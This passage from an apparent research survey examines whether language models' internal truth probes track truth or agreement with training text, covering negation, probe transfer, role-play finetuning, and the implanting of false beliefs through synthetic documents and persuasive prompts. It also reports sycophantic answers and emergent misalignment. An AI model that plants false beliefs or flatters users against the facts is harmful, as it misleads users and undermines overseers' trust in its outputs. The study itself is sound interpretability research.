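| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorising facts, and there was no abrupt second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. The probe scores are somewhat noisy, as the untrained model scored 0.38, below chance. More importantly for the proposed mechanism, they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. They present the toy circuit as one possible mechanism and expect large models to have others.

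Language models' ability to recognise surprising truths doesn't grow steadily during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of OLMo3, an open model family, saved during training. Their prompts contained obviously true and obviously false claims with correct labels, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The models then had to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and common misconceptions. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between labelling claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

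On one arithmetic test, where the answers in the prompt happened to go up by one each time, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion words and word fragments, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Wen and colleagues think shallow and general methods compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that recent training data may determine which kind the model uses. If so, a model can have learned to judge truth in some form and still fall back on what sounds plausible.

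### When the majority is wrong

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. The program that writes the corpus has a list of correct answers, but the model can identify them only because they appear more often than any alternative. The circuit therefore shows how a model could encode agreement with the majority, plus an estimate of how far a particular document agrees with it.

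In the mirror example, the model would store "bad luck" as the attribute of broken mirrors. If a document then contained the accurate correction that nothing happens, the terms would not cancel. The model would treat the correction as evidence that the writer was unreliable and become less confident that the rest of the document was correct.

The difference between true and false documents also disappears if the false examples all use a second fixed list of answers instead of random attributes. A model that had learned both lists but didn't use the first pair would split its prediction between two answers, in the proportions ρ and 1 − ρ. A model that used the first pair to identify the list could predict the last word exactly. This again reduces the expected loss by the binary entropy of ρ, so the incentive to track the latent variable is as strong as before. But the variable now records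 which list a document follows and, as with coherent errors, the text can't show which list is true. If the false list supplied 60% of the documents, it would be the majority view. The theorems don't cover this case, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are not uniformly random.

Finetuning experiments suggest that models favour sources that agree with other text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on invented biographies in which two groups of fictional newspapers gave conflicting details. For some of the invented people, extra texts without a named source supported one group or the other. For the rest, the training data contained only one text from each group. When the extra texts supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference between them. When they mostly supported one group, the model also favoured that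 group's details about the people without extra texts.

The same method could reverse a preference from pretraining. Without extra texts, the model favoured details written in newspaper style over those in novel style in 64% of comparisons. Adding texts that supported both styles equally removed the preference, and giving the novels nine times as much support reversed it. None of the biographies was true, so the model could only have been learning which sources agreed with the rest of the text.

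Clustering could still help a model where the majority is wrong, if reliable writers are recognisable from what they say on other subjects. Suppose careful writers produce 20% of the passages about broken mirrors, and say in 90% of them that nothing happens. Other writers say in 85% of their passages that a broken mirror brings bad luck. Overall, 70% of the passages then give the false answer. But a model that recognised a careful writer from the rest of a document would give the true answer a probability of 90% in that document.

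The toy circuit can't do this because it treats a single disagreement with the majority as a sign of unreliability. The model would have to weigh the claim about mirrors against many others on which the writer and the majority agree. It would also need some reason to answer as a careful writer would, because it would still give the 70 to 30 average for a question with no such context. Recognising careful writers would not help if they repeated the superstition as often as everyone else.

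## How well do probes find truth inside a model?

If pretraining leaves a truth signal in a model's activations, a probe should be able to find it. Researchers train most probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, which limits training to subjects where people know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this limit with a method that needs no labels.

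Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The probe gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which word ends the text. A consistent probe that swapped true and false throughout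 would have the same loss, so researchers need other information to determine which end of the direction means "true".

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the main objection. Once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it finds the next most prominent feature that gives a low loss, which may not be knowledge. That feature could be popular opinion, because people who believe a claim usually reject its negation. For the question "Do broken mirrors bring bad luck?", a probe for popular opinion might give "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1. A probe for truth would give the reverse, and both would have a loss of 0.01, so consistency under negation can't show whether a probe tracks truth or agreement with the training text.

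### Transfer and intervention

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to using labels but made the tests harder. They collected simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and ran them through LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, two open models from Meta. They read the activations at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Their *mass-mean probe* subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction.

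Probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with at least 92% accuracy. Number size and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this transfer is better evidence for a truth signal than a high score on more number comparisons would be.

The probes might still have detected how likely a text is, rather than whether it is true. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual content, which ended with either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. These probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones, especially where likelihood and truth diverge. For example, LLaMA-13B's most likely continuation of "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the statement false.

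The researchers also steered the models by adding the truth direction to their activations. Each prompt listed some translations marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with one for the model to mark. The researchers added the direction at the end of that last statement and measured how far the answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally marks true ones. In LLaMA-13B, adding a mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations to false statements scored 0.95. Subtracting it from true statements scored 1.41, and the model went from giving TRUE a probability of 77% to giving FALSE a probability of 92%.

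As a control, a mass-mean direction fitted only to likely and unlikely text still scored 0.61 when added and 0.60 when subtracted. The truth direction had a larger effect, but much of the steering was possible without fitting a direction to true and false statements.

### The problem with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that some earlier truth classifiers failed on negated statements, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. The classifiers had learned from statements without "not", and may have picked up something that correlates with truth only in such statements. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link a city with its own country, but only the first is true. A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would be right about every affirmative statement and wrong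 about every negated one.

Marks and Tegmark found signs of this in their data. The truth direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations, and the direction for "larger than" was nearly opposite to the one for "smaller than". Probes trained on both statements and their opposites transferred better.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that models use two directions. One, G, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". The other, P, separates them in affirmative statements but reverses in negated ones. The difference between true and false is then G + P for affirmative statements and G − P for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns G + P, and its overlap with the direction it needs for negated statements is

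(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G is longer than P, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, the two directions are at right angles and the probe is no better than chance. If P is longer, the probe scores true negated statements below false ones.

All three cases appear in a single model at different depths. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. G then became dominant in the middle layers, and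 the probes worked on negated statements too. The pair of directions thus seems to belong to an intermediate stage of processing, and a near-perfect probe from an early layer may have found only a surface feature.

Probes also found truth only in later layers when the model had to work it out, as with equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and claims about how many of five cities are in Germany. The truth of a claim that exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France was as easy to read as that of a simple fact, probably because a model can check both cities without counting. Probes transferred less well as the number of steps grew. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the truth directions and could improve transfer to factual statements. A truth direction found with one kind of statement, layer and prompt may therefore not work with others.

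### Fiction, flattery and reversed expectations

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

A probe's transfer to fiction is hard to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" agrees with a lot of text but describes no real event. A probe that scores it as true may be detecting agreement with that text. Or the model may represent the sentence as a claim about the novel, in which case it is true.

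The same probes failed on *sycophantic* answers, which a model gives to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with an invented user biography, such as one that included a PhD in mathematics, and the answer that this user preferred. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these answers, barely above chance. A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the information, but along a different direction.

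Post-training may have widened the gap. In the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before post-training. They scored 0.59 and 0.62 afterwards.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. A probe that detected only truth should score near 0 on these reversed labels, but the probes trained on ordinary truths again scored about 0.55. The instruction had therefore disrupted the signal they relied on.

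A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have a general truth direction that narrower training sets fail to recover. But this probe must rank true statements above false ones in ordinary text and below them after the dishonest prompt, so it can't simply be detecting whether a statement is true. It may be detecting something closer to whether the speaker is behaving as the context requires. Steering also gave little evidence that the model uses a general direction in its own reasoning. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it perform slightly worse.

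### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about the subject. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested sixteen open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Standard probes, including the mass-mean probe, often confidently classified these as true or false, even with an added calibration step that let them return "neither" when their scores did not clearly support one label.

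Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe combines three detectors, for true, false and neither, and reads the activations of every word instead of only the last. It classified the statements more accurately and transferred better between subjects. They also steered with its "true" direction and measured how much more this raised the probability of a sentence's correct ending than of a random ending of the same length. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations, versus 0.16 for the mass-mean probe and 0.41 for the two-direction probe of Bürger and colleagues.

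The "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not two ends of one axis. But the same result would follow from a simpler arrangement, in which a model has one axis, T, for truth and another, K, for how familiar the subject is. The "true" detector has to reject false and unfamiliar statements, so it learns T + K. The "false" detector likewise learns −T + K. If T and K are at right angles and equally long, the two detectors are also at right angles, even though truth has a single axis. The experiment does show that these models distinguish claims about familiar things from claims about unknown ones, and a probe with two labels can confuse this distinction with a difference in truth.

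Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much unfamiliar statements affect a truth probe. They trained the same kind of probe as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled the unfamiliar, invented statements as true and retrained it on the same activations. This changed 4.8% of the probe's judgements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicines and 40.6% of those about word meanings. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", changed at most 8.2% of judgements.

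Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The fictional statements had activations far from those of real facts, presumably because the models had been trained on stories containing them. The invented statements had activations much closer to those of real facts, so a probe could only classify them as true by moving its boundary through the facts. The make-up of the datasets may explain part of the 40.6%. The word-meanings dataset has 3,500 invented statements and about 2,500 true ones, so invented statements made up most of the "true" class after relabelling. But the medicines dataset has only 1,000 invented statements and nearly 3,000 true ones, and it was still less stable than the cities dataset.

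### How much the wording gives away

A probe can also succeed because the answer is visible in the text. In the statement "Ninety-four is larger than thirty-one", the word "ninety" is a strong clue that the statement is true, since few numbers in the dataset are larger. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured such clues by training simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. Only the part of a probe's score above such a classifier's accuracy can be evidence about the model. The classifiers' accuracy was near the 50% expected by chance on most datasets, but it was 97% to 99% on the number comparisons, so probes trained and tested on those comparisons reveal almost nothing about the model.

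Testing a probe on a subject it wasn't trained on is a better test, because clues from one dataset rarely help with another. Garg compared four of Marks and Tegmark's transfer results, for the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with those of classifiers trained on the same statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
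| Number comparisons, both forms | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, predicting from wording alone fell 51 points short of full accuracy, and the probes gained 48 of those points, or 94%. The second row is similar. In both rows, the training statements included opposites, so a clue that reverses between a statement and its opposite could not help the probe.

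In the other two rows, the training statements had only one form, and the results were much weaker. A statement containing "ninety" is likely to be true if it begins "ninety-four is larger than" and false if it begins "ninety-four is smaller than", so the wording classifier got every test statement wrong. The 13B probe did almost as badly, and the 70B probe did only slightly better than chance. On negated cities, the 70B probe did worse than the 13B probe and about as badly as the wording classifier. A probe can evidently find a truth signal beyond the wording, but whether it does depends on the training statements.

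These floors don't account for corpus agreement. Garg's classifiers were trained on only a few thousand short statements, so they couldn't learn that "Paris" appears near "France" far more often than near "Australia". A language model has learned this from its corpus. A floor for corpus agreement would need a classifier that was also given how often each claim, and each pair of names, appears in the pretraining text.

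### Do activations hold more than answers?

A truth probe would be most useful if it could correct the model. That requires the activations to contain information about correctness that doesn't reach the output. To look for such information, researchers usually probe the model's own answers instead of statements written by the researchers.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states (another name for activations) often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The linear model needed only a few dozen labelled examples, and the result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. A version trained on other statistics, with no labels for the one it had to estimate, also beat the written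 answers. This suggests that the linear model's advantage didn't come only from labelled examples revealing the statistic's typical range.

The evidence is mixed on whether probes can tell right answers from wrong ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers over fifty questions, and used the result to choose among the possible answers to new questions. On factual tests, this was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. They argue that hidden states contain a correctness signal that models fail to use. But the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from fifty labelled examples and the model's answer probabilities used none. A probe can learn from such examples what correct answers on a particular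 test tend to look like.

A fairer comparison is to train a predictor on information available outside the model, then measure how much adding activations improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding hidden states to a predictor based on the models' outputs raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database. Hidden states alone did better on the database task than on the multiple-choice questions, but the output-based predictor was already close to perfect there, so there was little room for improvement.

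*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared how well hidden states and features of the question, such as its category, predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Hidden states were 2.4 percentage points more accurate across all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones, but both differences were within the noise of the test. According to the paper, such results can be expected because correctness depends partly on the world, and a model need not represent how its answer relates to the world. By contrast, its activations must encode a decision to refuse at some point, since the model makes that decision itself.

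### When every true statement is also widely believed

Popular belief is almost always right about city locations and simple arithmetic, so a probe that detects popular belief would score as well as one that detects truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart with the statements they used.

The experiments rule out some simpler explanations. In the best transfer results, probes are more accurate than predictions based on surface wording or the likelihood of the text. Results on negated statements also weaken the idea that probes detect how often people write a sentence. Few people have written that Paris is not in Australia, yet probes on the middle layers classify such statements as true. For this to work, the model has to combine "not" with what it has learned about Paris.

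However, "Paris is not in Australia" still follows from what nearly all the text says about Paris. A model that checked each new sentence for consistency with the majority view would pass the negation and transfer tests, even if it had no other sensitivity to the facts. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues develops its truth direction in much this way, from the attributes that appear most often. Success on widely believed truths is therefore evidence that models encode whether a statement fits an accepted view of the world. A better test would be what happens when someone breaks a mirror, because a probe for truth should score "nothing happens" above "seven years of bad luck", while a probe for accepted belief should do the opposite.

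## When accepted belief and truth come apart, which does the model encode?

Popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, are an obvious test of whether a model encodes truth or accepted belief. Stephanie Lin and colleagues released the best-known collection, TruthfulQA, in 2021. Its 817 questions test whether a model repeats such misconceptions.

### Popular misconceptions

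Models could score better on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format by using test-taking tricks, such as picking the odd one out. In 2025 its creators replaced it with a choice between one correct answer and one false one, and recent models come close to the human baseline on this version. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer's wording can still indicate whether it is true. The paper trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer's wording: how many negative words it has, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, its word count, and how long and how varied its words are. Without the questions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly as true or false, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% when the count of negative words was removed.

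Negative words help because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, such as "nothing happens". As with Garg's wording classifiers, only the part of a probe's score above 68.9% can be evidence of anything more. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, and the classifier's AUROC on the remaining 476 of 790 was 0.53. They found the same flaw in other benchmarks, including HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.97.

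TruthfulQA also doesn't record how often the training text makes each claim. People often mention a famous misconception to correct it, so a model could learn the right answer from those corrections.

### Beliefs of the past

Past beliefs allow a more controlled comparison, because people in a given period accepted some claims now known to be false and rejected others. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used this contrast for ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical members of a period, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 falsehoods that the person would probably have accepted and 120 on related topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. The rejected falsehoods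 included invented historical events and errors that people had already corrected by the character's time.

The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, then applied it to the historical statements. It scored accepted falsehoods slightly lower than rejected ones, with averages of −1.10 and −0.97, while statements that were true both then and now averaged +0.41. If the probe detected claims that sound reasonable or that many people have believed, it should have scored the accepted falsehoods higher than the rejected ones. The two kinds of falsehood also had nearly the same scores in the unmodified versions of both models studied, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B.

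The models' activations did differ between accepted and rejected falsehoods. A second probe, trained to tell them apart, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means a right angle, and 1 means the same direction). This is only weak evidence that the truth probe is unaffected by what people used to believe, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The second probe may also have learned to tell real discarded theories from claims that a language model had made up. The similar truth scores are better evidence.

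However, the truth probe could be detecting what people believe now. Modern text mostly describes the aether as a discarded theory, so a model that only reproduced the views in its training text would also treat the aether as false. The labels don't separate truth from current belief either, because the instructions for the accepted falsehoods called for statements that are false by modern consensus. The experiment is evidence against a simpler explanation, that probes respond to how often a claim appears. The aether presumably appears in far more text than a falsehood invented for the experiment, yet it scored no higher.

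### Playing a character

Sturgeon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that plays Darwin also comes to represent Darwin's beliefs as true. They finetuned the models on 300 questions answered in character, after which the Llama model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. To compare models, they rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. On this scale, finetuning raised the score of accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements true in both periods scored 0.86.

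The model's behaviour also suggested weak commitment to these claims. The researchers wrote a false claim into the model's earlier answer and then objected that many experts disagree. The model defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on descriptions of the character's worldview, had a larger effect. It raised the probe score by about 0.12, and the model trained this way defended the false beliefs 62% of the time.

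The largest shift came from finetuning the Llama model on bad medical advice, which had nothing to do with history. This produced *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The model gave harmful answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0%. Its probe scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28, while scores for ordinary factual errors rose by only 0.01.

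The figures of 0.05 and 0.28 come from different statements, so they can't be used to compare the two kinds of training directly. Half of the statements behind the larger figure express judgements, such as that Stalin was a great leader, and a probe for factual truth has no clear right answer for these. But denials of atrocities are factual claims, and their scores rose by 0.29. The training also rotated the model's truth direction, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original, so the researchers measured these increases with a new probe fitted to the finetuned model. With the original probe, the scores for denials rose more, by 0.48.

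The training examples were about medicine, so they can't have raised the scores for atrocity denial by making those denials more common in the training text. They may have changed the model's estimate of what kind of speaker it should imitate, and so of which claims that speaker would accept. If so, the truth direction depends partly on an assumed point of view, as it seemed to when Ying and colleagues told a model to act as a dishonest person.

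### Implanting falsehoods

A researcher can also change what the training text says while the facts stay the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with *synthetic document finetuning*. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true, including its causes and consequences. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and continued training Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with next-word prediction. They did this for 24 false claims, usually implanting one per model.

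*Belief depth* is a measure of whether a model has really adopted a claim. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim like a known truth. For the cake claim, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

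Most implanted claims passed the behavioural tests. Models used the claims in tasks several steps removed from the training documents. The models usually kept the claims when told that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claims for four turns. In a version of Qwen3-32B with implanted claims, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken them. The model sometimes recalled that 350 °F is the usual advice and still chose 450 °F.

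For the third part, the researchers trained standard truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to each implanted claim and the truth it had replaced. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the replaced truth as false. Most claims met this test, except the most implausible ones. The probes had worked well on ordinary true and false statements, so faulty probes don't explain the result. The documents had changed which statements the model represented as true, although the facts had not changed.

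### A stricter probe

A standard probe might miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and known truths because its training data included no implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for any single direction that separated them. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that the documents had not covered. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. They included the implanted truths so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

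| Type of false claim | Example | Result of the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the end of the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Missed every claim |
| Event before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Caught |
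| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Caught |

The probe failed on later events because the model had no evidence against the false versions. No text in its original corpus reported how these events turned out. Some of the false versions were also more plausible than the truth, because the researchers had chosen surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and written false versions in which they had not happened. A model that has only read that nothing changed will represent that claim the same way whether or not it is true, which a truth-tracking model would not do.

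The earlier events are more informative, because the original corpus did cover them. For three of the five, the new documents had replaced the earlier information so completely that the probe could not recover the truth. The probe did better on these events when the researchers left the implanted truths out of its training, presumably because it could then also use signs that a claim came from synthetic documents. It still missed some of the earlier events and all of the later ones.

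### The "normalness" feature

Even when the stricter probe classified a false statement as false, the model may not have represented it that way. Slocum and colleagues examined the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features and shows which texts activate each one. Features for conspiracy theories and geography errors pointed towards the false end, as expected, but so did a feature for impossible hypotheticals, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light.

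Two features that pointed towards the true end had little to do with truth. One responded to what is statistically or socially normal, and the other to traditional or cautious choices. The researchers trace this "normalness" to the model that wrote the documents, which often introduced the false claims as surprising. Words expressing surprise were much more common in these documents than in ordinary web text. The probe may therefore have detected some falsehoods because the documents presented them as unexpected, rather than because the model still represented the original fact as true. A probe with this weakness would also tend to score surprising truths too low.

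### Why egregious falsehoods resist

Before finetuning, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each false answer. On most measures, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well finetuning implanted the false claims. Claims were easy to implant if the model already gave them some probability, and hard to implant if they contradicted basic knowledge.

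Finetuning only partly instilled the inverse cube law of gravity. The finetuned model used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage that stated the law, it labeled the law false. This is probably because gravity is connected to much more of what the model has learned than a golfer's choice of tour. The original training corpus describes orbits, tides and satellites, and the finetuning documents replaced very little of this. Finetuning instilled plausible claims with about 10,000 documents, while results for egregious claims kept improving up to 40,000.

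Models resist claims that conflict with the rest of the corpus, so this resistance doesn't show that they recognise truth. The corpus happens to be right about gravity. If every physics text in it had described an inverse cube law, the inverse square law would have been just as hard to implant. The resistance is still useful, because it takes far more text to implant a false claim that conflicts with many well-documented facts than an isolated one.

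### A readout without truth labels

The probes so far learned from statements that people had labelled true or false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead used a *Jacobian lens* on Qwen3-8B. The lens estimates which words a middle layer's activations make the model more likely to produce. They put a claim in the prompt and counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

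In the original model, the average count was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. In models finetuned on synthetic documents, it was 0.006 for the model's own implanted falsehood, about the same as for a true claim, but 0.324 for falsehoods implanted in other models. So finetuning removed the sign of falsity mainly from the claim the documents were written to implant. This result agrees with the standard probe results and doesn't depend on a set of labelled statements.

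Finetuning on confident text about one falsehood also made the models more likely to accept other falsehoods they had never read about. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things a 1% probability of being real, and the finetuned models gave them 34% on average. The gap between the probabilities for real and invented things shrank from 94 to 62 percentage points.

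### Effects of the preceding text

The text just before a statement can also change a probe's score, without any training. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this in versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some statements described a picture the model could not see. For instance, the claim that the children in the picture are wet might follow the sentence "Four children are playing in some water". The researchers then negated this sentence, replaced it with an unrelated one or random characters, or removed it.

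They defined a probe's error as the effect of an irrelevant sentence divided by the effect of the relevant one, so an ideal probe would have an error of 0. Suppose a probe gives "The children are wet" a score of 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the sentence about the water and 0.65 after an unrelated sentence. The relevant sentence moved the score by 0.3 and the irrelevant one by 0.15, so the error is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5.

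The probes generally responded to relevant sentences, but often to irrelevant ones too. The kinds of mistake varied with the layer, the model and the data. Schouten and colleagues also shifted the first sentence's activations along the probe's direction, which influenced where the second sentence fell along it. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions from a text, as well as reflecting those conclusions.

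For the picture, responding to the context is correct, because the preceding sentence is the only evidence the model has. But this means a score describes a statement in a particular context, and two scores may differ for reasons unrelated to truth. Even formatting can affect scores. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text. When they tested it on the same kind of statements in a chat format, its AUROC fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B but was still 0.92 at layer 56.

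### Belief or plausibility?

The probes in these results may measure something like belief, which training text can change, or they may measure plausibility, meaning how well a statement fits what the model has learned to expect. Belief and plausibility will often coincide, since people also tend to believe what they find plausible. But a model should rely on a belief when it reasons and defend it when someone objects, while it need not do either for a claim that merely sounds plausible.

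The role-play experiments give some support to the belief reading. Models finetuned on characters were more likely to defend false claims that had higher probe scores. The rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one above. Plausibility could explain this, since more plausible claims may both score higher and be defended more often. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced each claim's score with the change in its score during finetuning. The correlation with defending the claim fell only from 0.21 to 0.15, so initial plausibility doesn't explain all of the relationship, though both correlations are weak.

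Standard probes may, however, register whatever the model is treating as true at that moment, for whatever reason, rather than a settled belief. Slocum and colleagues also tried to convince the unmodified model of each claim with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They had another model write twenty persuasive versions for each claim and used the most effective one. The prompts reversed the standard probes' results for most claims, much as synthetic documents did, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Probes that measured settled belief should have given different results for the two methods.

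Models with emergent misalignment show the opposite mismatch, defending false claims at high rates even in the control categories, where the probe scores had barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general reluctance to back down. Defending a claim is therefore not a reliable sign of belief either, and the evidence is most convincing when the probe scores and the model's behavior agree.

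They agree for most claims implanted with synthetic documents, so belief is the better description there. But those beliefs came from false text, and the model held them as firmly as many true ones. On either reading, the probes don't meet the requirement for tracking truth, which is that their scores would change if the facts changed and the text did not. Slocum and colleagues tested the reverse case. They changed the text while the facts stayed the same, and the scores followed the text.

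The evidence therefore favours agreement with the training text, but the models seem to encode something closer to how well a claim fits everything else they have learned than to how often it appears. Discarded theories scored low despite their long history in print, and claims that contradicted much other knowledge were hard to implant. A model could still encode the truth where most text is wrong, if the correct minority fits better with the rest of what it has learned or comes from sources with a better record. None of these experiments tested such a case, because the synthetic documents about each claim all agreed with one another.

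## Which source does a model follow when its sources disagree?

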